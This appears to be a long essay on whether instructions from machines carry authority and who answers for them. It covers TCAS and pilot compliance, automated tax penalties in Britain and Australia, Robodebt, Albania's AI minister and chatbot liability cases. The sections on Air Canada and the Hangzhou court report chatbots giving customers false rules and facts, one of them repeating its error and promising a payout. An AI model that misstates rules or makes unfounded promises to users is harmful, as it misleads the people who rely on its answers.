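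The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but required pilots to follow its orders when they conflicted with the controller's, unless they invoked emergency authority. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". ICAO warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS order, but put the warning in a volume of mainly technical specifications. European guidance stated plainly that a pilot should obey TCAS over a controller, but it did not legally bind either airline.

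Obeying TCAS could also get a pilot into trouble. The manufacturer's guide warned that crews might hesitate to obey because of air traffic clearances or "fear of later scrutiny by authorities". A pilot who left the level a controller had assigned would have to explain why, with only ambiguous rules to support her.

A controller and TCAS had already given conflicting orders in a near miss over Japan on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS then ordered the 747 to climb and the other aircraft, a DC-10, to descend. The 747's captain kept following the controller while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both descended. The 747 dived at the last moment and avoided a collision, but about 100 people on board were hurt. The international rules were still ambiguous about which order to follow when the same conflict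 arose at Überlingen seventeen months later.

ICAO changed its procedures in late 2003. Pilots now have to follow a TCAS order even if a controller contradicts it, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. According to OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews and operators, the only exception is when obeying would put the aircraft in greater danger, such as from high ground or a stall. A pilot writes in Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that those who learned to use TCAS in the United States had always given it priority over the controller.

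Even before the change, once an aircraft left its assigned path to obey TCAS, the controller was no longer responsible for keeping it clear of others. Under American guidance from 2001, a crew who did not respond to a TCAS order effectively took responsibility for the outcome. The authorities a pilot answers to have told her to obey TCAS, so she has an excuse that an employee following an AI supervisor may lack.

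### How often pilots comply

Many pilots still don't fly the orders correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from Europe's busiest airspace to examine 1,176 orders that lasted at least eight seconds. It is the latest edition of a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. In *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, the same researchers classed only 38 per cent of orders as followed and 58 per cent as not followed or flown in the wrong direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the international federations of controllers and pilots, gives the wrong-direction share alone as 34 per cent.

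These figures overstate how often pilots disobey. The headline figure is based on whether the aircraft is climbing or descending at the required rate eight seconds after the order. But a pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react, and then pulls up as firmly as the standard requires, needs another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute. She has responded correctly but is slightly short of the required rate at eight seconds, although the study allows a margin of 300 feet per minute. If she was descending when the order came, she will be further behind.

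Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that accounts for reaction time and the aircraft's earlier movement. If the aircraft was descending at 1,000 feet per minute, for example, a climb of about 150 feet per minute after eight seconds counts as following the order. Compliance was markedly better when the researchers measured it 12 seconds after the order, though pilots still responded incorrectly to almost a third of orders. FlightGlobal reports that correct compliance with orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30 per cent, however long the order lasted.

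Radar shows what an aircraft did but not why. An earlier study, EUROCONTROL's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* (2017), surveyed pilots and put the share of orders not followed at around 11 per cent. The gap between the two studies is large, probably because pilots who respond late or too gently believe they obeyed. Pilots who did not follow an order and had no valid reason usually said that they had seen the other aircraft, or thought they had.

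Pilots take a risk when they rely on their eyes, especially at night. When the order to climb sounded in the Tupolev, the Boeing would have looked as wide as a two-millimetre dot seen from a metre away. Its lights were visible, but the BFU concluded that neither crew could have judged the other aircraft's height or path in time.

Poor training also plays a part. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5 per cent of pilots involved in such events had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that training improved compliance, while changing the traffic display had no significant effect. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the ordered manoeuvre, so the pilot only has to allow it.

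Pilots seem to disobey because they trust their own judgement more or fly the manoeuvre badly. Neither reason concerns the lack of a person behind the order. The figures also count against a simple version of the dependence claim, that people comply once a responsible institution stands behind a machine. ICAO, national regulators and the airlines all tell pilots to obey TCAS, but many still don't follow its orders correctly.

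### Answering for the system and for the order

TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb because it was about 50 feet higher than the Boeing, roughly the smallest difference the two altimeters could reliably detect. If the Tupolev had been 50 feet below the Boeing instead, TCAS would probably have instructed it to descend, as the controller did, and the Boeing to climb. The investigators could reconstruct why TCAS gave each instruction, but they could not ask anyone for their reasons, because no person had made the choice.

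Someone who answers for a system has to explain how it works, correct its faults and accept blame or pay compensation if its design or operation was negligent. By contrast, the Zurich controller was answerable for an order. He could have told the Boeing to descend instead, so he had to explain why he gave that instruction to that crew at that moment.

Courts dealt with both kinds of responsibility after the two accidents. In Japan, they convicted the trainee controller and the supervisor of professional negligence over a single mistaken instruction. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the company that ran Zurich's air traffic control, of negligent homicide. The controller had died by then, and the four were held responsible for how the company ran its operations. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide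 had already accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management.

Institutions answer for TCAS only as a system. Regulators certify it, investigators can demand its data, and its makers can be sued over a defect. ICAO corrected the priority rule, and a later version of the software made it easier for TCAS to reverse an order when both aircraft are moving the same way. No single body does all of this, but together they meet most of the conditions for being answerable.

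This supports a modest version of the entitlement claim, in which an institution can take the place of a person. It doesn't show that trust in TCAS would be unjustified without such an institution. Suppose the manufacturer had gone bankrupt and no authority accepted complaints, but the equipment was still just as accurate. A pilot with 35 seconds left would still be right to climb, and her deference would still pass Raz's test, because, as the BFU observes, she has no better basis for a decision than TCAS.

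TCAS's record alone could explain much of why pilots defer to it, but most pilots receive too few orders from the system to learn that record from experience. They have to rely on regulators and trainers to tell them how well it works. For this purpose, those people need to be honest and competent, but not necessarily answerable for accidents. Still, a regulator that expects to face an inquiry has more reason to check what it tells pilots.

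The record is also less useful when the right action depends on another crew. In 84 per cent of the encounters in Michalski and Drozdowski's data, only one aircraft received an order, and its pilot could reasonably obey because of the record. In the rest, both crews received orders, and climbing was a good idea only if the other aircraft didn't climb too. Before 2003, two well-trained crews could each follow their own manuals and fly into each other. A shared custom of obeying TCAS could have prevented this without an institution, and American pilots apparently had such a custom. But it had not spread everywhere by 2002, nearly nine years after the United States made TCAS compulsory. ICAO, by contrast, could require every airline to follow the same rule.

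Because of this record, TCAS has epistemic authority, in Bocheński's sense, on whether climbing is safer. Its deontic authority over a pilot who is also hearing a controller comes from ICAO's rule. ICAO issues the general directive to obey TCAS, as a city does for an adaptive traffic signal, although nobody issues the particular order to climb.

Anyone harmed by obeying a bad TCAS order can complain that the designers, regulators or trainers were negligent, but if they did their work properly, nobody is to blame for the order itself. Pilots can accept this because TCAS orders are rare and last only seconds, and because everyone on both aircraft wants the same outcome. Having nobody to blame is harder to accept when a computer's instruction serves the organization that sends it and the recipient has weeks to ask for reasons.

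## Tax and debt notices sent by computer

A penalty notice from a tax office is an instruction of this kind. The outcomes of several disputes over official letters in Britain and Australia have depended on whether a person had decided their contents.

### A penalty without an officer

Khan Properties, a British company, had to file its corporation tax return by 31 March 2017, but the return arrived on 16 May. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, imposed a late-filing penalty. According to Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017), the penalty notice came from "CT Services" and named no officer, although it was written in the first person ("I attach").

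The company appealed because its accountant had been delayed when HMRC suddenly withdrew its filing software. The judge in the First-tier Tribunal, Richard Thomas, also asked whether there was a valid penalty at all. Under section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970, an authorised officer may impose a penalty of whatever amount is correct or appropriate "in his opinion". Thomas held that the officer had to be a "flesh and blood human being" who decided on the penalty before a computer could send it out. HMRC's manual showed that its system issued these penalties automatically.

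Thomas also thought the notice should name the officer, so that the recipient would know where to address an appeal. Ross Martin's *computer not permitted to issue penalties* quotes Thomas's remark that this notice had no name on it "unless it is a Mr or Ms C.T. Services, which seems unlikely". The company won on this point, and Thomas added that it had a reasonable excuse anyway.

Parliament could have allowed a computer to do the job. Mazars' *Company tax return late filing penalty* (2017) notes that the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain national insurance decisions if an authorised officer is responsible for its operation. Thomas found nothing comparable in the 1970 Act. PwC's *penalties for late filing of returns* points out that he limited his ruling to corporation tax because the law on other late returns is worded differently.

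Another judge, Nigel Popplewell, heard the appeal of a company that had received three penalties totalling £1,750 under the same section 100 (*Expion Silverstone Ltd v Revenue & Customs*, First-tier Tribunal, 2018). HMRC's only evidence that anyone had determined them was a one-page computer printout. Popplewell told HMRC to name the officer and explain how and when the officer had decided. HMRC asked for more time because the question went "to the heart of how penalties are issued", and about two months later replied that its computer had issued the penalties automatically and it could not name anyone. Popplewell allowed the appeal. He also quoted HMRC's argument from an earlier case, where it had defended a different automated penalty by saying that section 100, by contrast, required an officer's decision.

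Both companies had filed late, and neither had to show that a human would have decided differently. But an officer might have charged Expion less. HMRC's tariff was £250 for a first failure, £500 for a second and £1,000 for a third, whereas the statute set only a maximum of £3,000 and left the amount to the officer's opinion.

The two rulings provide little evidence for the belief claim. Khan Properties complained about its accountant's difficulties, and the judge, rather than the company, noticed the missing officer. The judges also put the burden of proof on HMRC, whereas American traffic law presumes that a signal has lawful authority behind it until someone shows otherwise.

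### Parliament replaces the officer with the institution

The government announced on 31 October 2019 that it would change the law. Section 103 of the *Finance Act 2020* (2020) provides that anything an officer can do under tax legislation "may be done by HMRC", by computer or otherwise, with the same effect, and it expressly covers penalties under section 100. The section counts as always having been in force, except for taxpayers who had won against HMRC on this point in a court or tribunal before 11 March 2020 and whose rulings still stood on that date.

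Jesse Norman, the Treasury minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that the changes "merely clarify legislation". He said that the 1970 Act was designed for a paper system, and that HMRC's computers often give effect to decisions its officers have made (TheyWorkForYou, *HMRC*, 2020). That may describe the system as a whole, but HMRC had admitted in *Expion* that it could not find an officer who had decided on those particular penalties.

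In *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the Court of Appeal considered how much human involvement was still necessary. Marano did not file his 2012–13 tax return on time. HMRC eventually assessed him for £5.7 million in tax and added late-filing penalties, including one of £574,422. He challenged HMRC to prove that an officer was responsible for the original notice to file and the penalties.

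Shortly before section 103 became law, the First-tier Tribunal inferred that HMRC staff must have programmed the computer and so authorised what it sent. It said that the alternatives were a hacked computer or one that wrote its own programs, and that in 2013 it was not credible that "some sort of artificial intelligence" controlled HMRC's system. The tribunal's reasoning is an example of the belief claim, with the programmer as the responsible human.

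The Upper Tribunal called the inference speculation. It had held in *Rogers and Shaw* (2019) that a notice to file need not come from an identified officer, but that HMRC still had to show that the notice went out under some officer's authority. In Marano's case there was no evidence of who had set the computer's criteria, or even of whose computer it was, since *Rogers and Shaw* had revealed that HMRC outsourced some of this work. Marano would have won under the old law, but the Upper Tribunal held that under section 103 HMRC only had to prove that the notice was its own.

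The Court of Appeal dismissed his further appeal. According to Tax Journal's *P Marano v HMRC*, the court ruled that HMRC need not prove that an officer was involved in a statutory notice or assessment. The court expressly left open whether section 103 would allow a process with no human involvement. HMRC had described the section's purpose broadly. *Assessing by computer* (Whiscombe, 2024) quotes HMRC's statement that its large-scale automated processes had "always" had the full support of legislation.

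Thomas read section 100 as requiring a human to decide. Since section 103, HMRC can act as an institution, but it must answer for what it does. A taxpayer can still appeal to a tribunal, where HMRC has to justify the penalty, and a good excuse for filing late is still a defence. But he can no longer be sure that somebody looked at his case before the demand went out. This is a small loss when Parliament has fixed the exact penalty, because an officer would have had little to decide. It matters more where the law leaves the amount to someone's opinion.

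### A promise that nobody had decided to make

The missing human decision helped the person who received the letter in Britain, but in Australia it helped the tax office. Joseph Pintarich had filed several years' tax returns late and owed about A$1.16 million, made up of roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer named Ian Celantano took on the request and spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. Pintarich recalled being told that it would "all be over and done with" if he paid by February, and asking for this in writing so he could take it to his bank.

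The tax office sent Pintarich a letter dated 8 December under a deputy commissioner's name. It agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it called a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him money, and he paid on the due date. The tax office then told him it was still considering the interest, and in May 2015 it demanded another $344,604.90.

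Celantano had typed information into a template for bulk letters, and the system had composed and sent a letter he hadn't read. He told the court that the sentence about interest shouldn't have been there and that he couldn't explain how it had got in. He said he had only meant to take payment of the tax while he considered the interest, and his notes from the time supported this. He also believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to cancel more than $75,000.

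*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), in the Federal Court of Australia, depended on whether the letter was a decision to cancel most of the interest. If it was, the tax office had used up its power and could not decide again. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter's natural meaning was that the payment would settle everything, but two of them, Mark Moshinsky and Roger Derrington, ruled against Pintarich.

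They relied on a definition from a 1999 immigration case. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the definition requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. The letter was an objective manifestation, but neither Celantano nor anyone else had reached the conclusion it stated. Nor had anyone considered the matters on which the statute required the tax office to be satisfied before it cancelled interest, such as that the delay was not the taxpayer's fault or that cancellation was otherwise appropriate.

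Moshinsky and Derrington accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, and that people might wonder whether they could rely on official letters. They thought such a mix-up would be rare, and that an agency wanting to disown a letter would usually need evidence that the letter did not reflect a real conclusion. This letter never expressly mentioned the request to cancel the interest. Pintarich also had some warning, because statements of account sent in December and January showed the balance still growing.

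Duncan Kerr, the third judge, thought the test came from the wrong kind of case. The 1999 case was about whether a tribunal member who had signed a decision and handed it to the registry could still reopen it. Nobody doubted that he had made up his mind, so the court had no reason to consider what should happen if a decision-maker had not. Kerr accepted that decisions usually involve a human mental process, but wrote that this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already made decisions in bulk by computer, and at least one statute, on the registration of business names, treated a program's decisions as the agency's own.

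Kerr proposed asking instead whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether people in general would understand it as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, and the recipient could ignore it. Celantano's letter passed because he had the authority, the request was his to deal with, and he meant to send a letter about it. Kerr saw the case as no different from one where an officer dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it without checking. A court's order also remains a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge intended, and it stands until someone corrects it by a proper procedure.

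Kerr warned that, on the majority's approach, an agency could disown its letters by pointing to the private thoughts of its staff. He pointed out that the bank had also relied on the letter, so treating it as worthless might harm a lender that had no part in the dispute. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials and software shared more of the work.

The disagreement resembles an older one about whether a command needs a commander. The majority, like Kelsen, looked for an act of will behind the words. Kerr's test is closer to Raz's precondition, which requires only that a directive be presented as somebody's view of what its subjects should do.

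Kerr has the better argument about who should bear the risk. The tax office could have read its letter before posting it, while Pintarich had no way of finding out what Celantano had been thinking. The majority's strongest reply is that an official can't exercise a discretion by accident, and that public money shouldn't depend on which template he clicks. But this is an argument for letting the tax office correct the mistake and compensate anyone who relied on it, not for treating the letter as if it had never contained a decision. Pintarich's lawyers did try to argue that the letter was a binding contract, or that the office could not go back on a representation he had acted on. They raised both points too late for the court to consider them, so the ruling doesn't show that an institution can always disown what its computer writes. (An airline would later try to disown its chatbot's advice.)

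A rule requiring a human to make the decision can therefore protect the institution as easily as the citizen. Pintarich knew the name of the officer who had sent the letter and had spoken to him on the phone, but Pintarich lost because the court asked what that officer had been thinking.

His reliance is only weak evidence for the belief claim. He had just asked Celantano for the letter, so he had good reason to think it came from him. The bank's reliance is more interesting because the bank had not been part of that conversation, but it may have relied on the letterhead without forming a view on whether an official had checked the text.

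### How Robodebt made false debts

Pintarich's letter was a single mistake, but the government of the same country was already building a system that would send people hundreds of thousands of false demands. The scheme, which journalists called Robodebt, was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly understated their earnings. It began with a pilot in 2015, expanded in 2016 and ran until November 2019.

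Australian unemployment and student benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held only a total for the year or for the period of employment. The welfare department's software compared that total with the earnings the person had reported, and if they didn't match, it sent a letter asking for an explanation. If the person did not reply, or could not supply earnings for each fortnight, the software assumed they had earned the total evenly over the period. It then recalculated the benefit on that basis and sent a demand for anything the person had been paid above that amount.

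Suppose a stadium employs a woman all year but gives her shifts only during the season. She earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claims benefits. In this simplified example, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and she loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above $100. She reports her earnings honestly and receives the correct amount, 13 × $500 = $6,500.

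The software divides her $26,000 income for the year by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no work. On that figure, her benefit should have fallen by half of $900, or $450, to $50. The software calculates an overpayment of 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she owes nothing. In the scheme's early period the department could also add a 10 per cent recovery fee, which would bring the demand to $6,435, nearly everything she had received.

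Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, but people who move in and out of work are the most likely to need benefits. Before the scheme, officers investigated mismatches individually and often asked employers for records. They also sometimes averaged incomes by hand, which would have produced the same false figure for the stadium worker as the software did. Requiring a human to decide would have protected her only if that person had looked for her payslips.

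When he approved a settlement in June 2021, Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy said about 433,000 people had been affected. The government had wrongly claimed at least $1.76 billion from them and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Why people paid, and who answered

Most of the people who received a false demand paid at least part of it. Some had little choice, because the department deducted the money from their benefits or seized their tax refunds. The department had in effect made recipients disprove the debt, and others could not find payslips that were several years old or gave in when debt collectors called. The department also asked people to confirm their total income for the year on an online form. Many did so because the total was right, without realising that the software would then spread it over fortnights in which they had earned nothing.

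Some recipients told official inquiries that they had assumed the government must be right, or had blamed themselves for a mistake they could not remember making. This deference gives some support to the belief claim, but a person can trust a government department's figures without imagining that a clerk has checked them, much as De Laat's patient trusts the hospital. No survey seems to have asked recipients, before the scandal broke, whether they thought a person had reviewed their case. The nickname "Robodebt" suggests that the public was shocked to learn that no one had, although the name came from people who already believed the debts were wrong.

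Recipients could ask for an internal review and then appeal to a tribunal, so the department was formally answerable from the start. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal might have produced a binding ruling, but the department accepted the decision in that one case and kept sending other people demands based on averaging. Decisions at that level were not public, so other recipients had no way to learn that the argument had worked.

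The scheme ended soon after Deanna Amato, a local government employee, took the government to the Federal Court. Officials had demanded about $2,750 from her and seized most of her tax refund. When they obtained her actual earnings, they found she owed $1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaged income had not been enough to establish her debt. It later agreed to refund the money it had collected, and in 2020 it settled a class action for a further $112 million without admitting liability.

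A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". Holmes found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging on this scale would need a change in the law, and that the cabinet approved the scheme without hearing this. She found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal obstacle had disappeared. Morrison rejected the finding. Holmes also criticised other ministers and senior officials and, in a sealed chapter, referred some people for possible civil or criminal proceedings.

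Years passed before any individual was held to account. In September 2024 the public service commissioner announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The national anti-corruption body declined to investigate the people referred to it, then reversed its decision in February 2025. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, after evidence given to Holmes led claimants to reopen the earlier settlement.

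Robodebt does not quite establish the entitlement claim, because the figures were false, and that alone made people wrong to trust the notices. It does show that an institution can be legally accountable for years before anyone actually holds it to account. A right of appeal gives people little reason to trust a notice if the department can lose and carry on as before.

Holmes proposed a legal framework in which people could seek review of automated decisions, departments would explain in plain language how they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules behind it. She did not recommend that a human make every decision. The government consulted on such a framework from late 2024. A separate privacy reform requires organisations, from 10 December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies when they use software for decisions that could significantly affect people. In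 Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the general restriction on fully automated decisions, but people can still contest one and ask for a human to intervene. Like section 103, the Act places less weight on who makes a decision than on what people can do afterwards.

### A minister who cannot be sued

Albania's government presented the absence of a human as an advantage. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced Diella, an AI system, as a minister. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said Diella would award all public contracts and make them "100%" free of corruption, but his government gave no details of human oversight. He later told the *New York Times* that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals. Albanians who think officials take bribes might trust a tender more if they believed no official had touched it, which is the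 opposite of what the dependence claim predicts. Some social media users predicted that in Albania even Diella would be corrupt.

Diella could not be held legally responsible because it is not a legal person. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and operating it. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face Diella uses, objected that she had agreed to lend it only to an assistant on a government website, and she was able to sue the people and institutions behind Diella. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* lists the cabinet, the prime minister, a private company and the state agency for information technology. According to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), she wants €1 million and says that strangers now take her for a member of the government. In early 2026 a court in Tirana refused to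 suspend Diella but let the case proceed.

*Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the state agency had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026 the agency was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, according to *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026). Software that takes no bribes doesn't prevent corruption if the people who control it take them. A week later, Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to *Rama* (Zëri, 2026).

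## An airline chatbot that misstated a rule

Australia's tax office avoided being bound by a letter it had sent Joseph Pintarich because no official had decided what the letter promised. Air Canada tried to avoid being bound by its chatbot's words in a dispute over a few hundred dollars, and failed. A customer had relied on a rule the chatbot gave on the airline's website, then learned that the airline had a different rule.

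### A refund within ninety days

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a bereavement fare from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot how these fares worked. According to its reply, people who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a $794.98 ticket for the next day and, a few days later, an $845.38 ticket home.

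The reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out claims made after the trip. Moffatt applied on 17 November, within the 90 days, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chat. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still didn't get the refund.

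Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it had carelessly given them false or misleading information, that they had reasonably relied on that information, and that they had lost money as a result.

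Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and gave no reason. Taken literally, this would also have excused it for anything its human staff told customers. Rivers summarized the argument as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. The case is known for that claim, though the wording is his. The chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", he wrote, and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether on a static page or in a chat.

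Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the right rule on another page of its website. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. In effect, he was saying that Moffatt could reasonably take the chatbot's answer as the rule without checking it, even though the correct rule was one click away.

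Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to be the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost. (Rivers made two slips in his addition, each of $10 and each in the airline's favour. The fares and taxes he lists give damages of $670.88.)

Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, so thinking a person was typing the answer was not why Moffatt relied on it. But someone who pays full fare expecting a refund must expect somebody to pay the refund, and here only the airline could. This modestly supports the belief claim, if a company counts as the responsible party.

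An order from TCAS is worth following whether or not anyone will answer for it, but a refund rule is worth following only if the company will honour it. Even a customer who cares only about the likely outcome therefore has to think about the company. The dependence claim is almost certainly true for rules of this kind. Moffatt would hardly have spent the money if they had thought nobody would honour the chatbot's answer.

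### Losses and broken promises

Two German courts have since ruled against chatbot operators. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for what its website chatbot had told consumers, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. A Hamburg court ruled that operators are liable when their chatbots make false or defamatory statements that the public can see. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) reports that the case concerned Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had falsely claimed that a German association received government funding.

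In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled in favour of a chatbot's provider. The chatbot had told a user named Liang about a university campus that did not exist. City News Service reports that when he objected, the chatbot repeated the error, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and advised him to sue in the same court. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI has no capacity for civil rights and therefore cannot make "legally recognized expressions of intent". It also found that the provider had not authorised the chatbot to make binding promises, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. Sixth Tone reports that the court found the false information had not affected Liang's later decisions. Neither side appealed.

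Differences between the two cases help reconcile the Canadian and Chinese rulings. Moffatt lost money because he believed a false statement, whereas Liang could not show any loss and argued partly that the provider should keep a promise.

A passenger might fly to a funeral at full fare and ask Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares only after returning home. If she got the same answer as Moffatt, it would cover her, because it mentions people who have already travelled. Suppose she applied within 90 days and the airline refused. A claim for negligent misrepresentation would probably fail, because she had already paid and so lost nothing by believing the chatbot. To get her refund, she would have to show that the answer committed the airline to paying it.

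Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly left false information where customers would read it. He did not have to show that the chatbot was a speaker or that anyone meant its words. Rivers treated the chatbot as a medium, however it may have seemed to the person using it. The late passenger's case, though, depends on whether somebody gave her an undertaking, and if so, who.

### Speaking on the airline's behalf

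Philosophers use the term "speech act" for something a person can do by saying that she is doing it, such as promising, ordering or warning. Uttering the words isn't enough, because a man who mumbles "I promise to visit you" in his sleep has promised nothing. On the traditional view, he must also intend to affect his listener partly through her recognising that intention. Few philosophers want to attribute such a complicated intention to a chatbot. Philosophers haven't settled whether chatbots can even make assertions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think the idea deserves to be taken seriously but find the objections weighty.

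Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, avoid the problem of intention by treating the machine as a proxy, an approach they credit partly to Philip Nickel. They start with a human clerk who writes to a taxpayer on behalf of the state of Missouri to say that she still owes $198. Even if the clerk does not care what she makes of the letter, it is a demand from Missouri, because the state has authorised him to write and its tax rules already commit it to demanding that sum.

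They then imagine RobotCop, a police robot that stops speeding drivers, asks them to explain themselves, and decides between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- A machine can send messages on behalf of a principal (the person or body that authorised it) and keep within what the principal has already committed itself to.
- A proxy that does this performs speech acts for its principal, provided it has objectives in sending the messages. It doesn't need the more complicated intention.
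- A machine like RobotCop would have objectives, because the best explanation of its behaviour would mention what it believes and what it is trying to achieve.
- Machines that perform speech acts are therefore technologically possible.

Green and Michel don't include having objectives among the conditions in the numbered version of their argument. This seems to be an oversight, because without that condition the argument would also cover a camera system that automatically posts fines to drivers, and they doubt that such a simple system asserts anything.

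The argument is most useful for directives that nobody has individually decided on. If a state taxes all income at 6 per cent, it is committed to demanding $3,000 from a woman who earns $50,000, even if no official has heard of her. Green and Michel argue that the general rule and an authorised messenger are enough to make that demand, without the further act of will that Kelsen required.

But the account works less well for a machine that gets the rule wrong. Air Canada's policy was to refuse claims after travel, so the chatbot's answer fell outside the airline's commitments. On this account, the airline would have stated its rule through the chatbot if the chatbot had been right and sophisticated enough, but nothing makes the wrong answer a statement by the airline. Air Canada could be treated as committed to whatever its official chatbot told people, but then the condition would exclude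 nothing. Green and Michel say only that their conditions are sufficient, so they leave open whether the passenger who claimed late received an undertaking on some other basis.

They also describe a simpler idea, verbal signalling. A system designed to convey the information in its sentences signals that information even when the information is false, much as a harmless mutant frog with bright skin signals that it is poisonous. Rivers needed only a misleading signal on the airline's website to rule against the airline.

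In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) is stricter about who can be a proxy. He argues that a proxy must be an agent, able to act intentionally, and that the principal must have authorised it to do something the principal could legitimately do. If the proxy stays within its powers, the act counts as the principal's, and the principal must compensate anyone harmed. If the proxy exceeds its powers, the act counts as the proxy's, and the proxy must compensate them, though the principal may also be liable for poor supervision. For example, if a spokeswoman ignores her company's instructions, her announcement counts as her own act, not the company's.

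In Moffatt, this gives Air Canada a better argument than the one it made. A chatbot that invents a refund rule has exceeded its powers, so if it were a proxy, the chatbot would be liable for the debt first. The argument fails because the chatbot is presumably not an agent that can accept a role or pay a debt. Garcia-Godinez says that a dog cannot be its owner's proxy either, since nobody can authorise a dog to act for them. Air Canada's liability looks more like that of an owner whose dog has bitten someone, except that Rivers also found the airline careless.

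Customers and their lawyers may therefore be making a mistake by describing a chatbot as the company's representative. A company can say that a representative went beyond his instructions, but it can't say that about a faulty web page. The description would help only the late passenger. If a human employee had told her about the 90 days, she could have argued that the airline was bound because he appeared to have the authority to tell her. A court would have to decide whether software can appear to have authority too.

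### Orders by email

Uncertainty about who is speaking matters even more at work, where an employee may have to obey. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens considers emails that promise something, offer a job or give an order, when the reader can no longer be confident that a person wrote them.

Cousens presents this as a dilemma. If an order requires a speaker's intention and language models have none, employees should treat an email as an order only when they know a human wrote it. They often won't know, so people will lose the ability to give orders online. If employees instead keep treating emails as orders without knowing who wrote them, then a language model can give an order, and the usual theory of speech acts is wrong to require intention.

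Cousens prefers to give up the theory and suggests that a message gets its force from what it adds to the "conversational score". This is the philosopher David Lewis's term for a running record of what the people in a conversation have established. Suppose an employee receives an email from her manager's account telling her to cancel a delivery. If she ignores it, her colleagues will expect an explanation. On this view, that new obligation to explain herself could make the email an order, whoever or whatever wrote it.

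The dilemma is less severe if one separates the issuer of a message from its writer. A manager who lets software write his emails and sends them unread has still given orders, because he chose to send them under his own authority. A swindler's fake email from the manager is not an order, even though a human wrote it deliberately. The employee needs to know whether the manager or the firm will stand by the message, and she could often find that out by asking, without learning who wrote it.

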